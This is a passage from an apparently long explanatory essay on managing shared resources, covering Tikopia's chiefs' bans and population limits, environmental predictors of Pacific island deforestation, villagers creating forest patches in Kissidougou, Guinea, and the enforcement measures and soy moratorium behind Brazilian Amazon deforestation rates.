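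Parrotfish and porcupinefish were smaller after about 1600 than in the first phase of settlement. The other kinds showed no consistent change, and Perez found little evidence that people had depleted the reef as a whole.

Only 73 of the bones come from the middle phase, too few to show whether fish shrank and then recovered. About 85% of the bones are broken, so their measurements are minimum sizes. The thesis gives identical test results for the lower jaws of parrotfish and squirrelfish, which looks like a copying error, although other parrotfish bones also got smaller. The vertebrae, by far the largest sample, were bigger in the last phase than in the first, perhaps because people were catching a different mix of species. Perez also measured only the size of the fish, not how many were left.

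Even the parrotfish may have shrunk for reasons other than fishing. Sediment built the shoreline outwards over the reef, and a bay closed to form a lake. Parrotfish graze on algae that grow on coral, so a smaller reef gave them less food. If farming on the slopes supplied much of that sediment, the islanders harmed the fish without overfishing them, and a fishing ban would not have solved the problem. The bones don't show that the chiefs' bans rescued a depleted reef.

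### Chiefs' bans and the limit on births

Most of what we know about Tikopia's rules comes from Firth, whose *We, the Tikopia* appeared in 1936. The island had four clans, each with a hereditary chief. In principle the chiefs owned all the land, but commoners farmed it and passed it on to their sons. A chief could declare a tapu, a sacred ban, on fishing or on harvesting a particular crop, and lift it later. Chiefs also controlled the springs and could ration water during droughts.

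The chiefs had no soldiers to enforce these rules. People believed that breaking a tapu brought illness or misfortune, and on such a small island it was hard to break one unnoticed. Neighbours shamed thieves with mocking songs, and a chief could exile them. Commoners who thought an order too harsh could go to a maru, one of the chief's close male relatives. The maru carried out the chief's orders but also spoke for the people. He would bring the chief a gift and ask him to reconsider, which let the chief back down without losing face. These arrangements match several of Ostrom's principles, and in this case the evidence comes from an observer who lived among the islanders.

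Bans can protect a crop for a season, but the demand for food depends on the number of people. In a ritual speech every year, Tikopia's chiefs urged the islanders to keep the population from growing. Hardin wrote in 1968 that no prosperous population in the world was sustaining a growth rate of zero. Takács-Sánta and Bódi answer that Tikopia did. They are probably right about the island before the missions gained influence, but by 1968 its population had been growing for decades.

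Tikopian custom limited a family to four children. That rule alone could not have kept the population steady, because two parents with four surviving children double their numbers in a generation. Half of those children would have had to die young, leave the island or have no children of their own.

Takács-Sánta and Bódi describe how the islanders kept their population down. Couples practised withdrawal, and some unmarried women had abortions. The head of a family could forbid younger men to marry, so that the land passed undivided to their older brothers' children. These men could have lovers but were not supposed to have children. A father had the right to decide that a newborn should be killed.

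Other people died at sea. A chief could send an offender away in a canoe, which was practically a death sentence because there was no habitable island nearby. Some people set out voluntarily, to escape shame or because they preferred the sea to starvation. Others killed themselves by swimming out too far to return. These deaths limited the population, though the islanders didn't always intend them to.

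We don't know when most of these customs began. Takács-Sánta and Bódi date the first population controls to around AD 1000, but celibacy and withdrawal leave no archaeological trace. Firth arrived some nine centuries later, more than 20 years after the first missionary settled there. His evidence shows how the island worked shortly before he came, but it's much weaker evidence that the same rules had worked for centuries.

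### Who bore the cost

Newborns had no say, and the sources contain little about what their mothers wanted. Poor families were more likely to forbid sons to marry because they had less land to divide. Hungry people were more likely to steal food, and theft could lead to exile.

The chiefs ate even during famines, because islanders thought the health of the land depended on the health of their chiefs. Takács-Sánta and Bódi suggest that this helped the chiefs judge a crisis objectively. But people who never go hungry under a rule have less reason to notice when it is too harsh. Because the marus went hungry too, they gave commoners some protection, but they could only ask a chief to change his mind. Under Ostrom's second principle, those who gain more from a resource should contribute more, and in a famine Tikopia did nearly the opposite.

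Tikopian traditions also tell of whole groups being killed or driven out. In the version Jared Diamond retells in *Collapse*, one group lost its fish and shellfish when the bay closed, and exterminated another, the Nga Ravenga, to get more land. A generation or two later it attacked the Nga Faea, who fled to sea with little hope of reaching land. Firth considered war exceptional on Tikopia, and these stories may have changed as they were retold. If they are broadly true, the island's later stability depended partly on land taken from groups that had been killed or driven out.

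Other societies have limited their numbers through violence more regularly. In *Economics and the Easter Island Metaphor*, Dalton, Coats and Taylor summarise an account of the Tsembaga of New Guinea, whose growing herds of pigs invaded their neighbours' gardens. The resulting killings escalated into a ritual war, which reduced the human population, and the Tsembaga slaughtered most of their pigs to feed their allies. Then both populations started growing again. The forest survived, so an economist could call this cycle sustainable.

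Missionaries ended most of Tikopia's population controls, and by 1952 the island had about 1,700 people. That year a cyclone caused a severe famine, which Firth witnessed with his colleague James Spillius. Theft became so common that the fono, an assembly that met without the chiefs, spent most of its time on it. This fits a model by Pezzey and Anderies, described by Dalton and colleagues, which assumes that people obey conservation rules only while they have enough to eat.

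From 1929 to 1952 the population grew by about 1.5% a year. At that rate, keeping it at 1,200 would have meant preventing about 18 births a year or losing that many extra people to death or exile. The figure is rough because death rates may have changed for other reasons. In 1952 the islanders concluded that there were too many of them and favoured emigration, which had become practical by then. Like exile, emigration relieves pressure on land, but without the deaths, and it requires somewhere to go.

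### Erickson and Gowdy's comparison with Rapa Nui

In *Resource Use, Institutions, and Sustainability*, Erickson and Gowdy (2000) compared Tikopia with Rapa Nui using a predator–prey model, with people as the predators and the resource as their prey. They found that investing in human-made capital, such as tools, does not necessarily prevent booms and busts, but that conserving the resource and adapting institutions can be critical to keeping a population stable.

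Brander and Taylor's model can show roughly what limiting the population achieves. Without a limit, the population settles at about 4,790, with just enough food for births to match deaths. If the islanders hold it at 2,400, the resource settles at 9,120 units instead of 6,250, and each person has 46% more to eat. But better-fed people have more surviving children, so the population would grow by 4.6% a decade if nothing stopped it. To stay at 2,400, the islanders must prevent about 110 births every decade or lose that many people in some other way, and the equations are the same for contraception and infanticide.

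Erickson and Gowdy contrasted Tikopia's success with Rapa Nui, their example of a society that overshot its resources and collapsed. But genetic evidence suggests that Rapa Nui's population did not crash before Europeans came. If so, Rapa Nui can no longer serve as evidence of what happens to an island without limits, although Erickson and Gowdy's mathematics still shows that limits can stabilise a population.

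*Triumph of the Commons* presents Rapa Nui as a model of sustainability too. If that is right, both islands succeeded, but the suffering involved is well recorded only for Tikopia. A population that grows very slowly for centuries must have few births, many deaths or steady emigration. The Rapanui may have had customs as harsh as Tikopia's, or disease and hunger may have kept their numbers down without any rule. No anthropologist was there to record how their population stayed stable, and the lack of a record doesn't show that it was painless.

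### Soil, rainfall and island size

But Tikopia's people replaced their forest with useful trees, while Rapa Nui ended up with almost no trees. Rolett and Diamond (2004), in *Environmental predictors of pre-European deforestation on Pacific islands*, asked how much of such differences the environment could explain. They used early European visitors' descriptions to score 69 islands on how much forest had gone and how far planted trees had replaced it, and compared the scores with nine features of the islands.

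Deforestation was worse on dry islands, where trees grow slowly and fires spread more easily, and on cooler islands far from the equator. Old soils lose nutrients unless volcanic ash or dust from Asia replenishes them. High mountains help by catching rain. Small, remote islands have fewer tree species and fewer neighbours to trade with. Rolett and Diamond's method correctly identified Rapa Nui and two small Hawaiian islands, Necker and Nihoa, as most at risk. They concluded that the Rapanui had settled in "one of the Pacific's most-fragile environments" and were not unusually careless.

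Tikopia's small size and remoteness are disadvantages, but its climate is warm and wet. Breadfruit and Tahitian chestnut, two of its main tree crops, do poorly far from the equator. Even with Tikopia's chiefs and customs, the Rapanui could probably not have grown Tikopia's orchards.

Rolett and Diamond left culture out of their statistics. *Cultural and Environmental Predictors of Pre-European Deforestation on Pacific Islands* (Atkinson, Coomber and colleagues, 2016) added it for 80 sites on 67 of the islands. Neighbouring or related peoples may share both customs and types of forest, so the study corrected for this using a family tree of Pacific languages and the distances between islands. Rainfall remained the best predictor of deforestation. Five environmental features explained about 69% of the variation, and a model that also included irrigated farming explained 71%. Irrigation was associated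 with more deforestation, possibly because it fed larger populations. Island size no longer predicted deforestation, though smaller islands had more planted forest. *Predictors of pre-European deforestation on Pacific islands* (Schenk, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the 67 islands with different statistical methods and also found that rainfall mattered most for deforestation.

Culture seemed to matter more for replanting. Reliance on tree crops was the best predictor of planted forest, but this is nearly circular because tree crops are themselves a kind of planted forest. Ownership by chiefs or other elites also went with more planted forest, though the link disappeared once Atkinson and colleagues took tree crops into account. They suggest that elites may have been more willing to invest in planting. Tikopia, where chiefs nominally owned the land, fits that idea. Neither individual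 nor elite ownership predicted how much forest an island lost, which weakens the case that private property would have saved the trees.

These comparisons make it hard to credit Tikopia's trees to its institutions alone. They are much weaker evidence about its people, because they all measure the state of the forest when Europeans arrived, not how well people ate. None includes temporary bans or limits on births as variables. A favourable climate made the orchards possible, but the population could still have grown from 1,200 to 1,700, as it did once the old controls ended.

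## Guinea's forest patches and a disputed history of deforestation

Tikopia's first settlers burned forest to make fields, and later generations planted orchards. In Kissidougou, a prefecture in southern Guinea, West Africa, villagers seem to have grown forest on open grassland. French colonial officials, and the Guinean governments that followed them, believed that the villagers living in the forest were destroying it, and for much of the 20th century they tried to protect it from them.

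Kissidougou covers about 8,300 km² between the savanna to the north and the rainforest to the south. Most of it is grassland with scattered trees. Dense forest grows in strips along the streams (gallery forest) and in round patches, most of which have a village hidden in the middle. There are about 800 villages.

In the traditional account, the patches are the last remains of a great forest that farmers cut and burned. In *Misreading the African Landscape* (1996), the anthropologists James Fairhead and Melissa Leach argued instead that villagers had created forest patches around their homes, and that population growth had meant more forest.

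### A forest always about to disappear

The traditional account of deforestation dates from the start of French rule. In 1893 a Captain Valentin wrote that forest had covered the whole area until fairly recently. *Reading Forest History Backwards* (Fairhead and Leach, 1995) traces this idea through a century of official reports. The botanist Auguste Chevalier disagreed early on and presented Kissidougou's mix of forest, grassland and fields as a model for the colony. But during the drought of 1914 an agricultural officer named Nicolas, six months into his post, predicted that soon only "entirely naked blocks of granite" would remain. Foresters who visited in 1931 thought rice farming was ruining the remaining forest. Guinea's forestry policy of 1988 still included a warning that the patches might soon be gone.

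Reports kept changing the date when the area was supposedly still forested. A 1986 report placed the edge of the dense forest 30 km north of Kissidougou town in 1945. In 1991 a consultant supposed that there had been no fire-maintained savanna 40 years earlier. But Combes, the first Frenchman to enter the area's Kissi-speaking country, had marched through tall, burning grass in 1892–93 and found the villages inside clumps of forest.

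Botanists took Kissidougou's grassland for forest that people had damaged, because the area gets more than 1,600 mm of rain a year, enough for dense forest. They also took the mix of tree species at the edges of the patches as a sign that the forest was retreating, but a similar mix could grow at the edge of an advancing forest. Later observers made the same mistake with oil palms, which villagers had been spreading northwards into the savanna.

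### Photographs, archives and old people's memories

Fairhead and Leach compared aerial photographs from 1952, 1982 and 1991 with one another and with satellite images from 1989–92. They read archives going back to 1893 and recorded more than 200 hours of villagers' accounts of how they managed the land. Their later paper, *Webs of power*, summarises the results. The photographs showed forest patches forming and growing around new villages. The grassland between villages had gained trees in the north and east, and in parts of the south it had turned into forest fallow, land where farmers let trees regrow between crops.

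In most villages, elders said that their ancestors had settled in savanna or beside a gallery forest and encouraged trees to grow around the houses. Such stories can be slanted, because a family that claims to have found empty land is also claiming to have arrived first. Fairhead and Leach therefore also asked about everyday matters, which people had no obvious reason to invent. In the south, people had begun to fell trees when they made fields, roofed their houses with different materials, and found different edible fungi because the termites associated with the fungi had changed.

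The photographs are the best evidence, but they start in 1952, and for earlier decades there are only memories and written descriptions. In 1920 the district commandant wrote that Kissidougou's "forests" were clumps of two or three dozen hectares, with almost treeless savanna between them. Fairhead and Leach describe patches perhaps a kilometre or two across, and even a circle one kilometre across covers 79 hectares. That looks like a large increase, but neither figure comes from a survey. The commandant was also explaining why settlers could not plant coffee there, which gave him a reason to make the forest sound small.

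None of this rules out a much older forest. West Africa's climate has become wetter since the mid-1800s, after about 200 dry years, so the savanna might have gained some trees without human help. In neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire, forest has advanced into savanna despite regular fires. The strongest reason to credit the villagers is that patches grow around new villages and often shrink after people leave, which climate can't easily explain.

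### How a village grows a forest

Fire is the main thing that keeps trees out of the savanna. It sweeps across the grass every dry season and can set thatched roofs alight, so villagers keep it away from their houses. Much of the protection comes from ordinary work, such as cutting nearby grass for roofs and fences and clearing paths. If that leaves too much to burn, villagers cut a fire-break or burn a strip early, while the plants are still damp.

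During the growing season, villagers tether cattle on the grass just beyond the trees. The cattle manure the ground and eat grass that would otherwise burn, and young trees come up. The following year, the villagers have to tether the cattle farther out because the ropes would catch on the new growth, and the forest expands again. Trees that can survive fire usually come first. Their shade then allows rainforest species to grow from seeds carried by monkeys, birds and bats.

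Farming helps as well. Villagers pile soil into mounds and mix in weeds and crop waste, which lets rain soak in and makes it easier for trees to take root once the villagers abandon the field. In some places they grew forest deliberately. During the wars of the 1800s and earlier, they planted rings of fast-growing silk cotton trees, with thorn bushes between them, as fortifications. Later they grew forest to shade their coffee.

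Forest patches also disappear. When a village moves, fire may spread into its old forest, or farmers may clear the trees to farm the rich soil underneath. Fairhead and Leach described the creation and loss of patches as roughly in balance, while woody growth on the savanna increased.

Each extra animal in Hardin's pasture does a little harm that all the herdsmen share, but an extra cow near a village in Kissidougou could benefit everyone there by reducing the risk of fire. However, more trees can mean less grass, and villagers in the south-east lost pasture and kept fewer cattle where forest fallow replaced savanna.

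### Who owned the trees and who could light a fire

Anyone who planted or protected a useful tree in a village forest gained lasting private rights to it, but the village kept control of the land as common property. People could therefore invest in a kola tree, whose nuts are an important trade good, but could not fence off the forest.

The rules about fire were more elaborate. In the drier north, nobody could stop fire from spreading across open country, so villagers tried to control its timing. Early in the dry season, village authorities organised burning around houses, forest patches and sacred sites. Later they coordinated the burning of fields, so that one farmer's fire would not destroy a neighbour's unprepared plot. By the hottest weeks, when the fiercest fires arrived from elsewhere, much of the surrounding grass had already burned. Anyone whose untimely fire damaged property had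 to pay compensation. In the wetter, more crowded south, villagers could cut fire-breaks around whole blocks of fields.

These rules suited local conditions and carried penalties, as Ostrom's principles recommend, but none required people to grow a forest. Villagers wanted a mixture of vegetation, and often found low fallow more useful than tall trees. Fairhead and Leach thought the landscape depended less on village authorities than on many small actions by individuals and groups over a long time. Kissidougou is therefore good evidence that people can manage a dangerous shared process such as fire, though only weak evidence that a community can agree to conserve a forest.

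### Forest loss elsewhere in Guinea

Evidence from one prefecture can't settle what happened across West Africa. In *The ethnography of landscape*, Nyerges and Green (2000) re-examined the Kissidougou research alongside evidence of forest loss nearby, using satellite data and models of forest change developed for the Amazon. They wrote that the research "purports to challenge" the prevailing view, and questioned how far it applied to the wider Guinea savanna. Forest can grow around houses while it shrinks farther away, but Fairhead and Leach also found more trees on the land between villages, which weakens this objection within Kissidougou.

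Forests around other Guinean villages have shrunk, so living beside a forest evidently doesn't guarantee that people will maintain it. Soumah, Kokou and colleagues (2021), in *Analyse diachronique, grace aux images Landsat, de la dynamique spatiale des forêts*, measured 20 sacred forests in Upper Guinea, the region to the north. Their total area fell from 2,581 hectares in 1986 to 1,207 in 2017, a loss of 53%, mostly to farming. The researchers blamed population growth, weaker traditional management, the influence of Islam and the nearness of villages, which in Kissidougou had helped forests grow. They had deliberately chosen heavily used areas, so the figure is weak evidence about the average sacred forest. The first image dates from January and the second from April, and trees and grass may look different in those months, but the season can hardly account for a loss of more than half.

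Satellite images of Guinée Forestière, Guinea's southern forest region, show that about a quarter of the land lost tree cover at some point between 2000 and 2018. Small farms were the main cause that analysts could identify. The measure counts clearing but not regrowth, so it does not by itself confirm the disaster that officials had predicted for a century. Similar data from Global Forest Watch (2026), an online monitoring service, include the clearing of secondary forest, which has grown back after earlier disturbance.

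This matters where farmers rotate their fields. In Kissidougou, they typically clear a gallery forest, grow rice for a year, sometimes plant peanuts on part of the plot the next, and then let the trees regrow for eight to twelve years. Over 19 years, every plot in such a rotation loses its trees at least once, so a region with a quarter of its land in rotation could show a 25% loss even if its total forest area never changed.

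Rotation is unlikely to explain all of the loss. About 14% of the land in five protected areas also lost tree cover, and those areas are supposed to contain some of the region's best remaining forest. Fairhead and Leach themselves reported a huge increase in commercial logging in Kissidougou from the late 1980s, which was thinning out the large trees. They could be right about 1952 to 1991 even if the forest has declined since.

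Evidence from other countries also suggests that people created forest patches. *Exploring the West African forest island phenomenon* (Logah, Azeez and colleagues, 2024) compared soils at 11 sites in Burkina Faso, Ghana and Nigeria. Soils in the patches had much the same minerals as those in the farmland and savanna beside them but contained more carbon and nutrients. The researchers concluded that people had made the patches by improving the soil. Their results count against the idea that the trees simply grew where the ground was naturally different. But a surviving piece of ancient forest could also have the same minerals as its surroundings and richer topsoil, so these comparisons can't replace a record of what grew there before.

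### Fines, permits and bans on burning

Officials in Kissidougou at first fined village chiefs for forest clearance, at least in 1910, but the fines had little effect. In 1932 the colonial government created two forest reserves, which took control of land from people who had helped create the forest on it. Several patches near Kissidougou town became reserves in 1945. By the 1950s villagers needed a permit to cut even small trees of protected species, including trees they had previously held rights to. Foresters had chosen the species mainly for their value as timber.

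The belief that the patches were doomed also became a reason to log them. The post-war forestry plan included extracting their valuable timber before they disappeared. A sawmill opened in 1947, and by 1956 Kissidougou was Guinea's leading timber producer.

Fire policy did more to disrupt village life. A 1935 decree banned "wild" fires and allowed "useful" ones without defining either, but Kissidougou had only one forest guard to enforce it. In 1945 the government banned fires that spread across open land, except in December. It hired more guards, many of them former soldiers, and told them to act as a police force. Officials reintroduced early burning in the north in 1950, but took charge of it themselves. The rules became harsher after independence, and a 1972 law made setting a bush fire punishable by death.

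In the north, villagers still needed to burn, so they did it secretly and gave guards gifts or hospitality to stay away. They could no longer organise the burning openly or time it to a dry season that varied greatly from year to year. Fairhead and Leach found no evidence that the area burned each year had shrunk, but people remembered more damage to their plantations. In parts of the south-east, villagers considered the ban helpful because it reinforced fire-breaks they already used. The ban therefore worked better where it matched an existing institution than where it replaced one.

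Villagers adapted, and Fairhead and Leach concluded that local management never suffered a major breakdown. But the harm went beyond fire. *Landscape and tyranny*, Goudie's favourable review of their book, quotes their charge that the story of degradation had "reinforced ethnic stereotypes". Officials had long contrasted the forest-loving Kissi with supposedly destructive migrants from the savanna, although most Kissi families could trace their descent to such migrants.

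There were also financial reasons to keep believing that forest had been lost. Fairhead and Leach note that the forestry service earned money from permits and fines, and that its staff also collected informal payments. By the 1990s foreign donors were paying for environmental projects, and a senior local official openly urged people to seek that money. Villagers who hoped for a school or a road learned to agree with visitors about deforestation. Experts attributed the supposed decline to population growth, poverty and the "tragedy of the commons".

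Many of those visitors came in the dry season, when farmers were felling and burning, and missed the regrowth during the rains. An outsider can't tell from one visit whether a forest is growing or shrinking. He also can't see the agreement about who burns when, because protective and destructive fires both leave blackened ground. If he assumes there are no rules, he may replace a working institution with a worse one. That risk would have existed even if the forest had been shrinking, because villagers would still have needed early fires to protect it.

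From the late 1980s, more sympathetic reformers proposed giving communities a larger role in government plans and aid projects, but they repeated part of the mistake by assuming that village institutions had broken down and that everyone wanted tall forest and as little fire as possible. In 1993 a donor-funded project took 40 Kissidougou farmers to northern Mali to show them what their own land would supposedly become.

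## Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon and the attempts to stop it

Guinea's officials spent much of the 20th century predicting a loss of forest that they had never measured. Brazil contains about 60% of the Amazon rainforest, and its space agency, INPE, has used satellite images to measure forest loss there every year since 1988. Nobody seriously disputes that a vast area has been cleared, but people disagree about why clearing slowed so sharply after 2004 and later sped up again.

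### Why clearing paid

Much of the forest on the frontier belonged to the state, but for decades the state barely guarded it, so in practice it was open access. People competed mainly for the land under the trees. A settler or speculator who occupied public forest, felled it and put cattle on it could hope to get legal title later, or sell the claim to someone else who hoped to.

The economists Lee Alston, Gary Libecap and Bernardo Mueller showed around 2000 that land disputes gave both sides a reason to clear forest. Squatters cleared land to prove they were using it, and owners cleared it because the government could take land that looked idle. Congress also kept forgiving past offences. In 2017 it moved the cutoff for legalising occupations of public land from 2004 to 2008, which gave later squatters reason to expect the same treatment.

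Hardin recommended private property as a cure for overuse, but on the Amazon frontier the prospect of owning land encouraged people to destroy the forest, because clearing it was a way to gain ownership.

Cattle suited this purpose well because they need few workers, occupy a lot of land and can walk to a road. Most of the cleared land became pasture. Soy earns more per hectare but requires flat ground, machinery and transport. Farmers often planted it on old pasture but sometimes cleared forest for it. Growing demand for beef and soy, much of it from abroad, raised the value of cleared land.

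### The official figures

INPE's yearly survey, Prodes, covers the nine states of the "Legal Amazon". Its year runs from August to July, so the figure for 2026 covers August 2025 to July 2026. It counts old forest that people have cleared completely, but not forest that fire or logging has thinned. The table's figures up to 2024 come from INPE (2025). Those for 2025 and 2026 are the agency's first estimates, from INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2025 é de 5.796 km2* (2025) and INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2026 é de 3.335 km²* (2026).

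| Year | Forest cleared (km²) | Year | Forest cleared (km²) | Year | Forest cleared (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 27,772 | 2012 | 4,571 | 2020 | 10,851 |
| 2005 | 19,014 | 2013 | 5,891 | 2021 | 13,038 |
| 2006 | 14,286 | 2014 | 5,012 | 2022 | 11,594 |
| 2007 | 11,651 | 2015 | 6,207 | 2023 | 9,064 |
| 2008 | 12,911 | 2016 | 7,893 | 2024 | 6,518 |
| 2009 | 7,464 | 2017 | 6,947 | 2025 | 5,796 |
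| 2010 | 7,000 | 2018 | 7,536 | 2026 | 3,335 |
| 2011 | 6,418 | 2019 | 10,129 | | |

Clearing fell by 84% between 2004 and 2012, nearly tripled by 2021, and has since fallen by 74% to the lowest level on record. INPE normally revises its first estimates slightly. Its *Brasil alcança menores taxas de desmatamento da série histórica na Amazônia* (2026) gives the latest yearly fall as 41.8%, which implies that the agency has lowered its 2025 figure to about 5,730 km².

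Even in the best year on record, people cleared an area about 20 times the size of Rapa Nui. The yearly rate of clearing can fall again after a bad government or a price boom, but old forest takes far longer to grow back.

### How the measures work together

In 2004, during President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's first term, the government launched PPCDAm, a plan to control deforestation. INPE also started Deter, a system that scans satellite images for fresh clearings and sends alerts to the environmental police. Prodes is more accurate, but its maps come out months after the trees are cut. With Deter, inspectors had a chance to arrive while people were still cutting.

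Inspectors can fine offenders, seize or destroy their machinery, and place an embargo on the land, which bans production there. Buyers of crops or cattle from embargoed land can also face penalties. In 2008 the government also began requiring farm borrowers in the Amazon to show that they were following environmental and land-title rules.

A hypothetical land-grabber shows how these measures reinforce one another. He spends 400 to clear a hectare and can sell it for 1,000, a gain of 600. If he is caught, he is fined 5,000 and the land is embargoed, which lowers its price to 200. Only one fined offender in ten pays. If inspectors catch one clearing in ten, the fine costs him 50 on average and the embargo costs him 80, so he still clears. If alerts raise his chance of being caught to one in two, the average costs rise to 250 and 400, which together exceed his gain. Neither the alerts nor the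 embargo would have stopped him alone.

Protected areas work differently, by reducing people's hope of ever getting title to the land. Britaldo Soares-Filho and colleagues estimated in 2010 that new protected areas accounted for 37% of the fall in clearing between 2004 and 2006. The Brazilian research institute Imazon reports in *Sistema de Alerta de Desmatamento* (2026) that 72% of clearing in June 2026 took place on private land or land that someone was claiming, and only 1% on Indigenous land. Location explains part of that difference, since many Indigenous territories are far from roads, but roads and ranches surround others.

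### Using clouds to measure enforcement

It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether fines reduce deforestation, because inspectors go where people are clearing. Places with many fines therefore also tend to have lost a lot of forest, and a naive comparison could suggest that fines cause deforestation.

Juliano Assunção, Clarissa Gandour and Romero Rocha (2023), in *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*, used cloud cover to solve this problem. Deter's satellites could not see through clouds, so when clouds covered a municipality for much of a year, INPE issued fewer alerts there and inspectors imposed fewer fines, even if its farmers were no more or less eager to clear land than others. The economists used this to isolate the variation in fines that was unrelated to local demand for land, then checked how much forest each municipality lost the following year.

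Clouds also bring rain, which affects farming and makes forest harder to burn. The economists therefore controlled for rainfall and temperature, to avoid mistaking an effect of the weather for an effect of enforcement. They also allowed for clouds that could have hidden clearing in the Prodes images.

The study found that increasing enforcement by half reduced clearing by about 25%. It did not find that offenders had simply moved to neighbouring areas. This is strong evidence that enforcement works, but it doesn't show which penalty matters most, because the study used the number of fines as a measure of everything inspectors did on a visit, including embargoes and seizures.

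Landholders may also have learned to avoid detection by satellite. In *Are Brazil's Deforesters Avoiding Detection?* (2017), Peter Richards and colleagues found signs that they had shifted some clearing to places and types of forest that the official system did not track. Similarly, the catch rate for cod stopped being a good guide to the stock. But hidden clearing would have had to exceed 11,000 km² a year to explain most of the fall in recorded deforestation between 2004 and 2012.

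### Satellites without sanctions

Jair Bolsonaro's presidency, from 2019 to 2022, was an unintended test of what satellite alerts achieve by themselves. The satellites kept working, but his government shelved the 2004 plan and stopped imposing sanctions based on satellite images alone, according to ABC News' *Brazil says Amazon deforestation fell to the lowest level since 1988* (2026). In August 2019 it dismissed INPE's director, Ricardo Galvão, who had defended the agency's figures after Bolsonaro called them false.

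People cleared 45,612 km² of forest in those four years, 60% more than in the previous four. Lula returned to office in January 2023, revived the plan and brought back officials who had written it. His government restored the satellite-based sanctions and gave more money to municipalities that reduced deforestation. Banks also blocked more farm loans on environmental or social grounds, with the number rising from 527 in 2023 to 8,808 in 2024.

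The timing mostly fits the view that enforcement drives the rate of clearing, but clearing rose by 65% between 2012 and 2018, before Bolsonaro took office. One likely reason is the Forest Code of 2012, which forgave much of the illegal clearing done before July 2008 and may have led landholders to expect another pardon. Public spending cuts during the recession that began in 2014 probably weakened enforcement too.

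### The soy moratorium

Private companies ran a separate system. In 2006 Greenpeace campaigned against soy from the Amazon, and large buyers, especially in Europe, came close to a boycott. Environmental groups then reached an agreement with Abiove, the association of Brazil's main soy traders (Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues, 2026, *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon*). The traders promised not to buy or finance soy from Amazon land cleared after July 2006, a cutoff the parties later moved to July 2008. A joint working group used satellite images to check which fields broke the rule.

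Hannesson's model helps explain why competitors kept this promise for almost 20 years. A few companies bought most of the region's soy, and satellites made cheating fairly easy to detect. A trader who cheated could have bought from more farms but risked losing European customers. The threat that deterred cheating came mainly from buyers, whereas in Hannesson's fishery it comes from the other fleets.

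In *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (2015), Holly Gibbs and colleagues found that nearly 30% of soy expansion in the Amazon replaced forest in the two years before the moratorium. By 2014 the share was about 1%. Farmers had nearly stopped planting soy on newly cleared land, but they could still plant it on old pasture and clear forest elsewhere on the same property for cattle.

Robert Heilmayr and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, therefore measured all clearing, whatever its purpose. They compared land suitable for soy with unsuitable land, before and after 2006, in the Amazon and in the neighbouring Cerrado, a savanna region outside the moratorium. Suppose that after 2006 yearly clearing fell by 1 percentage point more on suitable land than on unsuitable land in the Amazon, but by only 0.3 points more in the Cerrado. The 0.3 points would reflect things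 that affected soy farming in both regions, such as prices, and the remaining 0.7 points would be the effect of the moratorium.

The real estimate was 0.66 points, which means that the moratorium saved about 18,000 km² of forest between 2006 and 2016, give or take 9,000. That is about 1,800 km² a year, while yearly clearing fell by 23,000 km² between 2004 and 2012. Clearing had also nearly halved before the moratorium began, so the moratorium can explain only a small part of the decline. Heilmayr and colleagues also concluded that it depended on public land registries and satellite monitoring to work.

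### Did the clearing move elsewhere?

If soy farmers or ranchers who could no longer clear soy land in the Amazon moved to the Cerrado, they spared Amazon forest but cleared vegetation in the Cerrado instead. Extra clearing there, or on Amazon land unsuitable for soy, would also inflate the moratorium's benefit in the estimate by Heilmayr and colleagues, because it would increase deforestation in the areas they used for comparison.

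*Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation in Brazil* (Nelson Villoria and colleagues, 2022) uses an economic model to estimate that 43% to 50% of the clearing that such policies prevented moved elsewhere in Brazil. Little clearing moved abroad, because the foreign farmers who expanded most were in the United States and already had the land. If the same share applied to the 18,000 km², the net saving would be 9,000 to 10,000 km². This estimate is rough because the model also covered other policies.

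Recent changes in the Cerrado only partly support the idea of displacement. According to slides by Almeida (2026) of INPE, clearing there rose from 6,319 km² in 2019 to 11,012 km² in 2023. In 2023 it increased slightly while clearing in the Amazon fell by 22%, as we would expect from displacement. But from 2019 to 2021 clearing increased in both regions, and since 2023 it has fallen in both. The Cerrado lost 5,517 km² in 2026, half as much as in 2023. Displacement may still have added to the Cerrado's losses, but it can't account for the recent drop in the Amazon.

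### How the moratorium ended

Brazilian law lets landowners in the Amazon's forests clear up to 20% of their property, but under the moratorium the main traders refused to buy soy grown on newly cleared land, even if the clearing was legal. Dialogue Earth reports that two farming associations also objected that the agreement limited the state's power to set its own rules.

In 2024 the soy-growing state of Mato Grosso passed a law to deny tax benefits to companies that joined agreements stricter than environmental law. Justice Flávio Dino of the Supreme Court (STF) first suspended the law, then allowed its tax rule to take effect from 1 January 2026. He reasoned that a state need not give new tax breaks to companies that demand more than the law does, according to the STF's summary in *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT* (2025).

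The antitrust authority also began investigating the traders as a possible cartel in 2025. In November of that year, Dino suspended all court and administrative cases about the moratorium until the Supreme Court could decide (STF, *ADI 7774 TPI / MT*, 2025). *Sustainable soy* (Chandrasekhar, 2026) described companies facing both the cartel investigation and the loss of their tax benefits. Traders risked prosecution if they refused soy from cleared land together, and a trader that refused it alone would lose business to rivals.

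Abiove and the large traders withdrew from the soy moratorium in January 2026. Repórter Brasil's *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (2026) names ADM, Bunge and Cargill among the companies that left for fear of losing state tax incentives worth billions of reais. Companies could still stay if they gave up Mato Grosso's tax breaks, but Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026) found that by July the moratorium's website no longer listed any signatories.

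On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium was constitutional but upheld the state laws against it. *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (Sá Pessoa, 2026) reports that Abiove welcomed the ruling but spoke of the agreement in the past tense. The court also ended the other cases about the moratorium, including those at the antitrust authority, according to O Tempo's *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça* (2026). Traders could therefore make such an agreement again, but they would lose tax benefits for doing so.

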